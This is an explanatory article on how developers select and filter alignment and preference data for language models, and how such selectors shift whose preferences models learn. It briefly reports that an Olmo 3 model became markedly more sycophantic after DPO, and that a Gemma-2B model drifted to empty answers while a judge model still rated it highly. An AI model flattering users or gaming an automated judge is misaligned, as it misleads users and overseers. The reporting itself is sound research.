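# Novelty-seeking data selection and whose preferences a model ends up learning

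## How alignment data is collected and cut down

Novelty-seeking data selection means choosing training examples because they differ from the other available examples. It is one of several rules that language model developers use when they prepare alignment data. Alignment data consists of the conversations and human judgements that developers use to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers people usefully. Developers usually collect more of this data than they train on. The full collection is the candidate pool, and a rule that decides which examples to keep is a selector.

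A selector changes the proportions of a dataset even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a tenth of a pool is tax questions, and a selector drops half of them as near-duplicates but keeps everything else. Tax questions then make up about a twentieth of what remains, and every other topic's share rises slightly. Because the model is trained on the judgements that are kept, the choice of selector partly determines whose preferences it learns.

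### One prompt's way into training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure that later developers adapted. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose a customer types that prompt into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and the selectors keep it.

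It may then go to an annotator, a person who judges model answers or, at this stage, writes one. The annotator writes five good ideas, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make that text more probable. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to the answer. Fine-tuning looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

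$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples that the developer kept.

Alternatively, the model writes several answers and the annotator ranks them. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine at a time. Each ranking yields a set of comparisons, which are records that an annotator preferred one answer to another for the same prompt, such as a list of practical steps over a list of uplifting mottoes. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Developers use many comparisons to train a separate model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would prefer them.

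To get from choices to scores they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other and $r(x,y)$ for a score,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over the recorded comparisons.

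If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the practical steps, and the reward model can fit this pair freely, the loss is lowest when $P$ equals the observed share of 0.70, which puts the steps $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ points ahead. If a selector then removes 15 of the 30 dissenting comparisons and none of the others, the share rises to 70 out of 85, or 82%, and the lead grows to 1.54 points, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

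OpenAI then trained the language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this stage needed no human labels, so a user's prompt can shape the model even if no annotator has judged an answer to it.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, give its loss in a form equivalent to

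$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and $s(x,y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become through training than it was under that copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $s$ in place of the reward model's score, so the arithmetic of the 70 and the 30 still applies.

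### Writers, topics and judges

Alignment data samples three populations: the people who write prompts, the topics they raise, and the people who judge the answers. For InstructGPT, none of these samples resembled the general public. OpenAI's customers wrote the prompts. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. Nearly half of their prompts (45.6%) asked the model to compose something, 12.4% asked open questions, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. About 40 contractors judged the answers, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, yet only one contractor judged most comparisons, "for cost reasons".

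Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judges mattered. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, compared with 72.4% on the groups used in training. The drop was small, but OpenAI had picked all of these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the experiment does not show how well the models would predict the choices of a more varied set of judges.

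Filtering one population, such as annotators, also affects others, such as prompts. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip prompts that they lacked the expertise to judge, so hiring partly determined which subjects and languages received comparisons at all. The link is tighter when annotators write the prompts themselves, because dropping an annotator also drops their topics. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' public documents, notes that annotators wrote the prompts for Anthropic's early work and for Meta's Llama 2.

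The effect of judges on topics is easiest to see in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team deliberately chose prompts that varied in topic, complexity and language, and drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team then kept the three scores closest to one another, and discarded the example if even those differed by more than two points.

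If five people give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the rule keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records that the second answer is better. It drops the scores of the two people who clearly preferred the first. If only three people had judged, with scores of −2, 1 and 2, the rule would have removed the whole example, including the prompt. The stated reason is that such a task was "overly subjective", or that annotators had missed something. Either way, the prompts most likely to be removed are those on which people disagree. The rule also raises the dataset's agreement score, which is 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues list the filter among the causes of that high figure.

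### Reasons for discarding

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30. This figure is rough, since it is based on what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers, and it covers only labour. A synthetic comparison costs them one to two cents, with one language model writing both answers and another picking the better one. A thousand dollars buys 769 human comparisons, or about 98,000 synthetic ones on general helpfulness. These prices give developers good reason to choose prompts before any annotator sees them, and a strong temptation to do without annotators. In experiments on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness at every budget up to $1,000. However, a language model graded those results. On 50 test comparisons, it agreed with one human checker 72% of the time and with another 76%, while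 the two checkers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

Removing prompts can also save money on computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, states that reinforcement learning for its seven-billion-parameter reasoning model used about fourteen times as much computing to generate answers as to learn from them. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training signal for an answer is its score minus the group's average. If every answer earns the same score, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from them. So the team had the model try each prompt eight times in advance and removed the prompts it got right six or more times.

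Repetition wastes computing too, and it encourages a model to memorise. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a set of Portuguese models, justifies removing duplicates with a 2022 finding: models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages ten times less often and needed fewer training steps. That finding concerns the bulk text used early in training. Comparisons can also contain less obvious repetition, because every answer in a ranking appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after one pass. They fixed this without discarding any data by processing all the comparisons from a prompt as one unit.

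Removing noise is the least straightforward reason for cutting data. Annotators misclick and misread instructions, and developers don't want to train on those errors, but a selector can detect only that two people disagreed. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets, one of them the predecessor of NVIDIA's. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that holds more widely, a filter that treats disagreement as noise mostly discards examples that are ambiguous or on which people honestly differ.

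### Recipes from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI used simple rules to select prompts for InstructGPT. It removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per user ID, and filtered out personal information. The first rule compares only wording, so a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a hobby might be removed because it starts like one about a career, while a differently worded request for help with a dull job would stay. Under the cap, someone who had sent 2,000 prompts could contribute no more than someone who had sent 200.

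By 2024 the process had more steps. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company sorted its training examples by topic and used its own models to score them for quality and difficulty. An example counted as high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter or if Llama gave it full marks. A prompt counted as more difficult the more separate intentions it contained and the higher Llama rated it on a three-point scale. Meta then applied semantic deduplication, which removes examples whose embeddings are nearly the same even if the wording differs. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. Meta grouped the dialogues into clusters, ordered each cluster by quality times difficulty, and worked down from the top, keeping a dialogue only if it was not too similar to any already kept. The career prompt would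 now be dropped if Meta had already kept a similar but more complex request for motivation at work with a better answer.

Meta also discarded comparisons in which the annotator found one answer only slightly or marginally better. Annotators differ in how strongly they express their preferences, so this rule can remove more of some people's judgments than others'. In NVIDIA's data, such weak preferences were more common in the non-English part, which a separate firm had handled. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firm's habits or easier prompts explain the difference. On data like theirs, Meta's rule would discard a larger share of the non-English comparisons than of the rest.

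Meta noticed and repaired one side effect of its filtering. When it kept only programming examples whose answers earned a perfect score for correctness and style, its benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. The team then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. In Meta's published topic shares, general English makes up 82% of the comparisons but 53% of the fine-tuning examples, while reasoning and tool use rises from 6% to 21%. Selection is only part of the cause, since Meta also added synthetic examples for particular skills. Chalkidis also points out that it is unclear whether Meta deduplicated and scored the comparisons too or only the fine-tuning data.

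The *Olmo 3* recipe of December 2025 gives the most detail of the three about topics. Many of its everyday prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The team removed some requests for images, which the model cannot make, and some of the excessive greetings. For the reinforcement learning stage, it also limited role-play by capping each character at ten mentions. One character, Natsuki, had 1,284 mentions in an intermediate set of 57,819 examples, so fewer than one in a hundred of them survived. The cap is sensible as a rule about topics, but it affects almost entirely one group of users.

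Part of the pipeline no longer uses human judges. To build preference pairs for its reasoning models, the Olmo team had a large model and a much smaller one answer each prompt and counted the large model's answer as preferred. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using the same method with the same two models. The formulas above work unchanged on such pairs, but $y_w$ now means "written by the stronger model". These pairs can still teach a preference that nobody stated. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate at which a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. The rate was lower when the stage used only pairs judged by another language model, GPT-4.1.

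### What developers disclose

Few developers publish recipes this complete. Chalkidis checked the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) against ten questions and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). The documents mostly make clear what task annotators performed, such as ranking answers or choosing between two. They give much less detail on how developers chose prompts and what they filtered out. OpenAI published nothing on either point after InstructGPT, and Google gives no information on filtering preference data for Gemini or Gemma. Alibaba says it chose prompts for Qwen 2 by diversity, richness of meaning and complexity, but does not make clear whether it chose prompts for the preference comparisons this way.

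Developers now publish less about their annotators. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their annotators' age, sex and education in 2022, but Xu and colleagues, drawing on the same survey, conclude that major developers have virtually stopped reporting these details since. Only Anthropic released its comparisons, about 160,000 of them. Chalkidis allows for innocent explanations, including the move to synthetic data and a shift of attention towards reasoning and agents. A company that doesn't mention a filter may not use one, but without disclosure outsiders cannot compare the data collected with the data kept. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not even explain how human comparisons are used in training.

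## Novelty: what selection rules reward

Developers who describe their selectors often say they select for diversity. For the first Qwen models, Alibaba built a system of about 6,600 detailed prompt tags, then balanced diversity and complexity when choosing prompts for its reward model (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). But "diversity" can mean several things, and different rules for selecting diverse prompts can keep quite different ones from the same pool.

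Novelty is how much a single example differs from the others, while diversity is how much the examples in a selection differ from one another. Coverage is high when every example in the pool is similar to at least one selected example. Ten prompts that are odd in different ways make a diverse selection, but they cover a pool of mostly ordinary prompts badly. Difficulty and uncertainty depend on the model as well as the data. Difficulty is how badly the model does on an example, and uncertainty is how low its confidence is, which can be measured without the correct answer. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a difficult example need not be an uncertain one.

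### Distance rules on a line

An embedding usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose for simplicity that it contains only one, so that every prompt is a point on a line. Of the 102 prompts in the pool, 101 are evenly spaced from 0 to 10 (at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), and the last is an outlier at 20. The developer can label only two.

Farthest-first selection starts from some prompt and keeps adding whichever one is farthest from everything chosen so far. With $S$ for the chosen set and $d$ for distance, the next prompt is

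$$x_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{x}\ \min_{s\in S}\ d(x,s).$$

If the rule starts at 0, it picks the outlier at 20 next. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this rule to choose images for labelling. They wanted to shrink the covering radius, the largest distance from any image in the pool to the nearest labelled one. (Minimizing this radius is called the k-center problem.) They proved that the covering radius limits a model's average error over the pool if the model fits its labelled images perfectly and similar images tend to have similar labels. A new label improves this guarantee only if it shrinks the radius, and a single remote image can keep the radius large until the rule picks it.

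On the line, choosing 0 and 20 leaves a radius of 10, because the prompt at 10 is that far from both. The best possible pair is 5 and 20, with a radius of 5. Farthest-first's radius is never more than twice the best possible, and here it is exactly twice. But even the best pair includes the outlier at 20, so a better search would still select it. The method favors outliers because its goal is to shrink the largest distance.

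Facility location looks at the total instead. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, score a selection $A$ from a pool $V$ as

$$F(A)=\sum_{v\in V}\ \max_{a\in A}\ \text{sim}(a,v),$$

so each prompt in the pool contributes its similarity to the closest chosen prompt. On the line, this amounts to making the total distance as small as possible. The best pair is 2.5 and 7.6, with a total of 139.9, of which the outlier accounts for 12.4. Choosing 0 and 20 would give a total of 505. Researchers describe both rules as promoting diversity, yet farthest-first takes the outlier at the first opportunity and facility location leaves it out.

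Bukharin and colleagues add one prompt at a time, always the one that raises the score most, instead of searching for the best pair directly. Their method starts in the middle of the line at 5 and next takes a prompt near 8.4, which saves 88 units of distance, whereas the outlier would save only 15. The outlier's exclusion depends on the budget. The best selection of six prompts includes it, because a sixth prompt in the crowd would save less distance than the outlier.

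A minimum-distance threshold, the kind of rule that Meta applied to its Llama 3 dialogues, keeps a prompt only if it is not too similar to any already kept. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives the test as

$$\max_{s\in S}\ \cos\big(f(x),f(s)\big)<\tau,$$

where $f$ turns a text into its embedding, the cosine measures similarity, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Semantic deduplication is the same test with $\tau$ set so high that only near-copies fail. The threshold has no natural value. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, used 0.3 with one model's embeddings and 0.1 with another's.

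The order in which the selector considers prompts also matters. Meta started with the best and most difficult dialogues, while Yang and colleagues chose at random among the prompts that passed. Suppose that on the line the selector has kept the prompt at 5 and requires a distance of at least 3. Then 43 prompts are still eligible: the outlier and 21 at each end of the crowd. A random choice has a 1 in 43 chance of picking the outlier. But if the selector continues until no more prompts pass, it is certain to keep the outlier, along with only three of the other 101 prompts.

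Another approach sorts the pool into clusters and draws equally from each at random. The clustering algorithm, k-means, groups prompts so that each is close to the average of its cluster. With two clusters, k-means splits the crowd near the middle and groups the outlier with the upper half, where it has about a 1 in 50 chance of being picked. With three, the outlier is alone in its cluster, so equal draws always include it. On real data, Yang and colleagues used both 100 and 1,000 clusters with the same model.

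### Rules that depend on a model

Unlike these distance rules, difficulty rules take account of how well a model already handles a prompt. The Olmo team, for example, had its model try each prompt eight times. *MADS* (2026) describes a rule that compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the instruction in front of it, and counts the example as difficult if the instruction barely helps. For comparisons between two answers, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures difficulty by the gap between their scores.

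Uncertainty rules use almost the same number. In active learning, the developer chooses which examples to label by how much the model is expected to learn from them, and uncertainty is the usual guide. *CoAct* (2026) gives one version, which computes

$$\big|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big|$$

for each pair of answers and sends the pairs with the smallest values to annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small gap means a prediction that people would split almost evenly. Another version ranks prompts by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.

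The size of a predicted gap between two answers is separate from the uncertainty around it. Suppose a model puts one gap at 3, give or take 2, and another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but only the second leaves the winner in doubt, because its range includes zero. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many existing methods waste labels on the first kind of pair because they select pairs only by the width of the estimate. Their algorithms put labels on pairs whose range still includes zero.

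Zhao and Jun's approach would pay for extra labels on contested prompts, many of which NVIDIA's filter removed. If each pair is considered alone, one on which annotators split 70 to 30 needs about two dozen labels before the winner is reasonably clear, while one on which they split 52 to 48 needs about 2,400. A real model needs fewer because it also learns from similar pairs, but the closest contests still need the most labels. The theory assumes that one set of true scores lies behind everyone's choices, and the extra labels serve only to find out which answer wins. Once they establish that 52% prefer the first answer, the algorithm needs no more labels for that pair.

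Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, start from a rule that treats a divided public differently. They train $K$ small models on the labels collected so far. If model $k$ gives probability $p_k$ that an annotator will prefer the first answer, the value of a new label is

$$U = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k),$$

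where $H$ is entropy, here 1 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. If every model predicts 50%, then $U=1-1=0$. The models agree that people are divided, so another label would teach them little. If half of them predict 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but each model is fairly sure of itself, with an entropy of 0.29. Then $U=0.71$, and the pair is well worth a label.

Used alone, this rule tends to choose many similar pairs at once, because the models are unsure about all of them for the same reason. Melo and colleagues therefore add a novelty score,

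$$e(x)=\log D(x)-\frac{1}{m}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big).$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, for some fixed $k$, so it is large where prompts are sparse. $n(x)$ is the number of chosen prompts inside that distance, and $m$ is the length of the embedding. The function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, so a prompt's score falls as the selector picks others near it. On the line, with $k=1$, $D$ is 0.2 for the crowd and 20 for the outlier, so the outlier's score starts $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ higher.

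Selecting data by both uncertainty and novelty required 33% fewer labels than random selection on human judgements of Reddit post summaries, and 68% fewer on judgements of news article summaries. An earlier attempt by other researchers, using uncertainty alone, had found no benefit over random selection. This is good evidence that a novelty term can help a model predict people's choices with fewer labels. However, summaries are a narrow task, and the study measured how well the model predicted judgements overall, which can improve without any gain for people whose judgements are unusual.

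### The NovelSum formula

Yang and colleagues combined distance and density in a novelty score called NovelSum. They compare it to judging the novelty of a research paper, which depends on how far the paper departs from closely related work and on the standards of its field.

The calculation begins with the distance $d(x_i,x_j)$ between two examples in the selection. A proximity weight then makes near neighbours count for more. If $x_j$ is the nearest example to $x_i$, its weight $w(x_i,x_j)$ is 1. The second nearest gets ½, and the tenth nearest gets 1/10. A density factor adjusts for how crowded the surroundings of $x_j$ are:

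$$\sigma(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(x_j,N_k(x_j)\big)}.$$

Here $N_k(x_j)$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $x_j$ in the whole pool. In a crowded region these distances are small, so the factor is large. The novelty of an example, and the diversity of the selection $X$, are then

$$v(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i} w(x_i,x_j)^{\alpha}\,\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j),\qquad \text{NovelSum}(X)=\sum_i v(x_i),$$

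with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $K=10$ in the main experiments.

The distances from the prompt at 5 on the line to its ten nearest neighbours add up to 3, while the outlier's add up to 104.5. A given distance therefore counts about 5.9 times as much from the prompt at 5 as from the outlier, since $\sqrt{104.5/3}\approx 5.9$. This weighting is meant to give credit for fine distinctions in crowded subjects such as mathematics and programming, where two examples can look alike and still teach different things.

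NovelSelect, the matching selector, repeatedly adds the example with the highest novelty relative to those already chosen. The density factor depends on the examples already chosen, not on the candidate, so it doesn't hold outliers back. If only the prompt at 0 has been chosen, each candidate's score is its distance from 0 multiplied by the same constant, so NovelSelect next chooses the outlier at 20, as farthest-first would. The two rules also resemble each other on real data. Yang and colleagues measured coverage with a facility location score, on which higher is better. NovelSelect and farthest-first both scored 2.73, while random selection covered the pool better, scoring 2.99.

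To test the formula, the team used several selectors to draw 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from a pool of about 396,000 English conversations. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and had GPT-4 judge the results on two sets of test prompts, MT-bench and AlpacaEval. NovelSum's correlation with the scores was 0.97, against 0.86 for the best of 11 earlier measures of diversity. With a Qwen model and 25 datasets, the figures were 0.90 and 0.76. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) includes NovelSum among its seven measures of diversity.

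The 0.97 correlation is probably due in part to easy contrasts between datasets. Of the 20 ways of building a dataset for the Llama model, eight filled it with copies, in the extreme case by repeating one example 10,000 times. A measure gains a good deal of correlation just by ranking these datasets low. The correlation also depends on the settings. It falls to 0.55 without the proximity weights and to 0.76 with $\beta=1$.

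The test also doesn't measure whether the selected data represents users. GPT-4 scores the quality of answers to fixed test prompts, and those scores could rise even if some of the people who wrote the original conversations disappeared from the training data. Before measuring anything, Yang and colleagues removed short texts and texts largely outside English, which cut the pool by more than a fifth. They say they removed the short texts partly because these may be outliers in the embedding space. The test therefore can't show how NovelSum treats such outliers, and people whose conversations were short had no chance of selection.

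### Comparisons with random selection

NovelSelect produced better models than random selection. Its average score was 78.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5 for random selection, and 6.47 out of ten on MT-bench, compared with 6.18. Other selectors did less well, and one of them, the minimum-distance threshold, scored below random selection on both tests.

In a more recent comparison, Cui, Cui and colleagues (*H-MSAE*, 2026) chose 50,000 examples from a public collection of 939,000 and fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes. The table shows how far the average benchmark score (out of 100) was above or below that of random selection.

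| Selector | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| Clusters, with ranking by quality | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Difficulty | +1.0 | +1.1 | +2.9 |
| Threshold, with quality and complexity scores | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Most of these gains are modest, and each comes from a single training run. The last column probably overstates the selectors' advantage, because the largest model trained on random data scored 13 points lower in mathematics than the middle-sized one, which looks more like a bad run than an effect of size. Still, facility location beat random selection at all three sizes, while the threshold did not.

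Cui and colleagues' own selector did better still, with gains of 2.6 to 4.3 points. It rewards coverage of topics but weights each example by a quality score, because rare or noisy examples can otherwise score highly for coverage alone. In a separate experiment, removing the quality weights lowered the smallest model's average from 46.8 to 45.4.

Bukharin and colleagues found a similar balance in 2024. Adding coverage to a selector based on quality mainly helped on the prompts their models handled worst. A reward model's scores rose by 5.2% on the lowest-scoring tenth, while scores for the best answers hardly changed. Putting too little weight on quality made results worse again. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring who is badly served, but it groups results by score rather than by user.

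All of these results concern fine-tuning on written answers. For comparisons, the most direct challenge to selection rules came in April 2026 from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, a model keeps writing new answers as it trains, another model judges selected pairs, and DPO updates the first model after each batch. The paper compares random pairs with an uncertainty rule that picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. *CoAct* does the opposite in that last step, although both works draw on the same 2024 paper by William Muldrew and colleagues, so rules called "uncertainty-based" can pick different pairs.

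The uncertainty rule brought no consistent gain over random selection. Oh and colleagues compared the two across 27 combinations of model, judge and task. They measured win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of the model before DPO. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. The uncertainty rule also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the nine seconds for random selection. They argue that a modern model's fresh answers are already varied and informative enough for a random sample to work well.

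The uncertainty rule did help keep one fragile model, Gemma-2B, stable. In harmlessness training with two of the judges, random selection reduced the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 points on average, though results varied hugely between runs, while the uncertainty rule left accuracy almost unchanged. The rule did not always protect accuracy. On a general instruction-following task with another judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under either method. With one judge on that task, a Llama model lost nine points under the uncertainty rule and gained one under random selection.

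A model, rather than a person, judged all of these answers, and its judgments were not always reliable. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering, until all 16 sampled responses were empty, while its win rate according to the judging model rose above 70%. The study also covers only models of up to seven billion parameters and, more importantly for novelty, tests no rule based on diversity. It is good evidence against using this particular uncertainty rule, but it doesn't settle whether novelty-seeking is useful.

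A month earlier, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had reported large gains from active selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open models, predicted each answer's quality with a margin of error, and chose two answers for a language model to judge. Their best selectors pick one answer likely to be very good and another likely to be much worse. DPO on such pairs raised a model's mean benchmark score by 0.120 to 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs improved the model more than training on 60,000 random ones.

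A rule that looked only for the most uncertain pair did worse than random selection, with a gain of 0.016. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a clear difference in quality gives a cleaner training signal than a comparison between two strong answers. Zhao and Jun preferred near-ties, but their goal was to predict the winner of every pair. The right pairs to label depend partly on whether the developer wants an accurate reward model or a better-performing language model. Even random selection did well for reward models, raising their benchmark score by 0.278, while a method that always paired a large Qwen model's answer with a small one's raised it by only 0.100. The Olmo team used that pairing method, and it slightly outperformed all the selectors when the goal was DPO.

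The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Oh and colleagues' rule also looked for large gaps, but only among one model's answers. Thirty models of very different strengths produce answers with much larger gaps, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Neither study tests whether seeking out unusual prompts helps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, every prompt supplies one comparison, so each topic and user has the same share of the comparisons as of the prompt pool.

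*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test of prompt selection using human labels. The selector measures how much a reward model's predicted preferences vary across pairs of answers to the same prompt, and keeps the tenth of prompts with the most variation. A model trained on that tenth won 37.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while one trained on the full dataset peaked at 36.5%. Selection therefore gave about the same result with far fewer labels. However, if the reward model predicts an even split for every pair of answers to a prompt, the variation is zero and the prompt is among the first to be discarded. Where those even splits reflect real disagreement among annotators, the selector removes contested prompts, which the win rate can't reveal.

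## Weight: how a filter gives some sources more say

Discarding part of a dataset affects the training loss in the same way as keeping all of it and giving some examples more weight than others. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, a selector dropped 15 of the 30 comparisons that favoured the uplifting mottoes. The reward model would have learned the same scores from all 100 comparisons if each of those 30 had counted half as much as each of the other 70.

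Suppose a pool holds $N$ examples, a selector keeps $n$ of them, and the model's loss on example $i$ is $\ell_i$. Training minimises the average loss over the kept examples, and

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}\ell_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\ell_i,$$

where $r_i$ is $N/n$ for a kept example and 0 for a discarded one. The right-hand side is an average over the whole pool in which example $i$ has weight $r_i$. For a group of examples, the average of these weights is the selection ratio, the group's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool. A ratio above 1 means that the selector over-represents the group.

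A group's weight is its share of the selected data divided by its share of the original pool. If tax questions make up a tenth of the pool and a selector drops half of them, their weight is 0.53 and the weight of everything else is 1.05. The Olmo team's cap on role-play characters gave Natsuki a weight of about 0.008, ignoring other cuts made at the same time. Weights always average 1 across the pool, so one group can gain only if another loses.

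Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, write the loss the same way for online selectors, which score examples during training and can pick the same one more than once. An example's weight then depends on how many times the selector is expected to pick it.

The equivalence holds for the loss, but not for everything in training. Training on a tenth of a pool for the usual number of steps repeats each example ten times as often, which makes memorisation more likely.

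### Groups and covariance

Let $a_i$ be any number attached to an example. It could be the length of the answer, or it could be 1 if the person who wrote the prompt belongs to some group and 0 if not. Write $\bar a$ for its average over the pool and $\bar a_{\text{sel}}$ for its average over the selection. Because the weights average 1,

$$\bar a_{\text{sel}}-\bar a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-1)\,a_i=\text{Cov}(r,a).$$

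The average shifts by exactly the covariance between the attribute and the weights. This is the first term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies to learning algorithms as well as to natural selection. The second term covers changes in the individuals themselves, so it is zero when a selector only keeps or drops examples, but not when a developer also edits them, as Meta did when it revised answers to its hardest programming prompts.

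If a group makes up a share $p$ of the pool and has selection ratio $r_g$, the covariance is $p(r_g-1)$. A group with 10% of the pool and a ratio of 1.5 therefore gains five percentage points and makes up 15% of the selection.

The derivation holds even if the selector has no information about who belongs to the group. Suppose a tenth of all prompts come from people writing in their second language, and their novelty scores follow a bell curve of the same width as everyone else's, but with an average half a standard deviation higher. The two curves overlap heavily, but a selector that keeps the most novel tenth of the pool still takes 20% of its prompts from second-language writers, twice their share of the pool. Their share of the selected prompts rises to 28% if the selector keeps only the top hundredth, and falls to 13.5% if it keeps the top half.

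The group can gain even if its average score is the same as everyone else's. If its scores are spread one and a half times as widely, it supplies 19% of the top tenth, because more of its prompts have extreme scores. A developer who compares only average scores would miss this.

Many real associations are weak, and a filter that acts through them shifts weight only slightly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among light users (active on ten days or fewer) and 8.9% among heavy users (active on 26 days or more). A selector that made programming conversations twice as likely to be kept would favour heavy users, even without data on how often each person used Copilot. But on these figures, it would raise their weight relative to light users by less than 4%.

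The strictness of the filter matters too. When a selector simply keeps or drops each example, the covariance can be written as

$$\text{Cov}(r,a)=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_a,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between an example's survival and its attribute, and $\sigma_a$ is the attribute's standard deviation. The middle factor is 3 for a selector that keeps a tenth of the pool and about 10 for one that keeps a hundredth. Yang and colleagues kept 10,000 of 396,000 conversations, which makes it 6.2. At that level, a correlation of only 0.05 is enough to move a trait that half the pool shares by about 16 percentage points.

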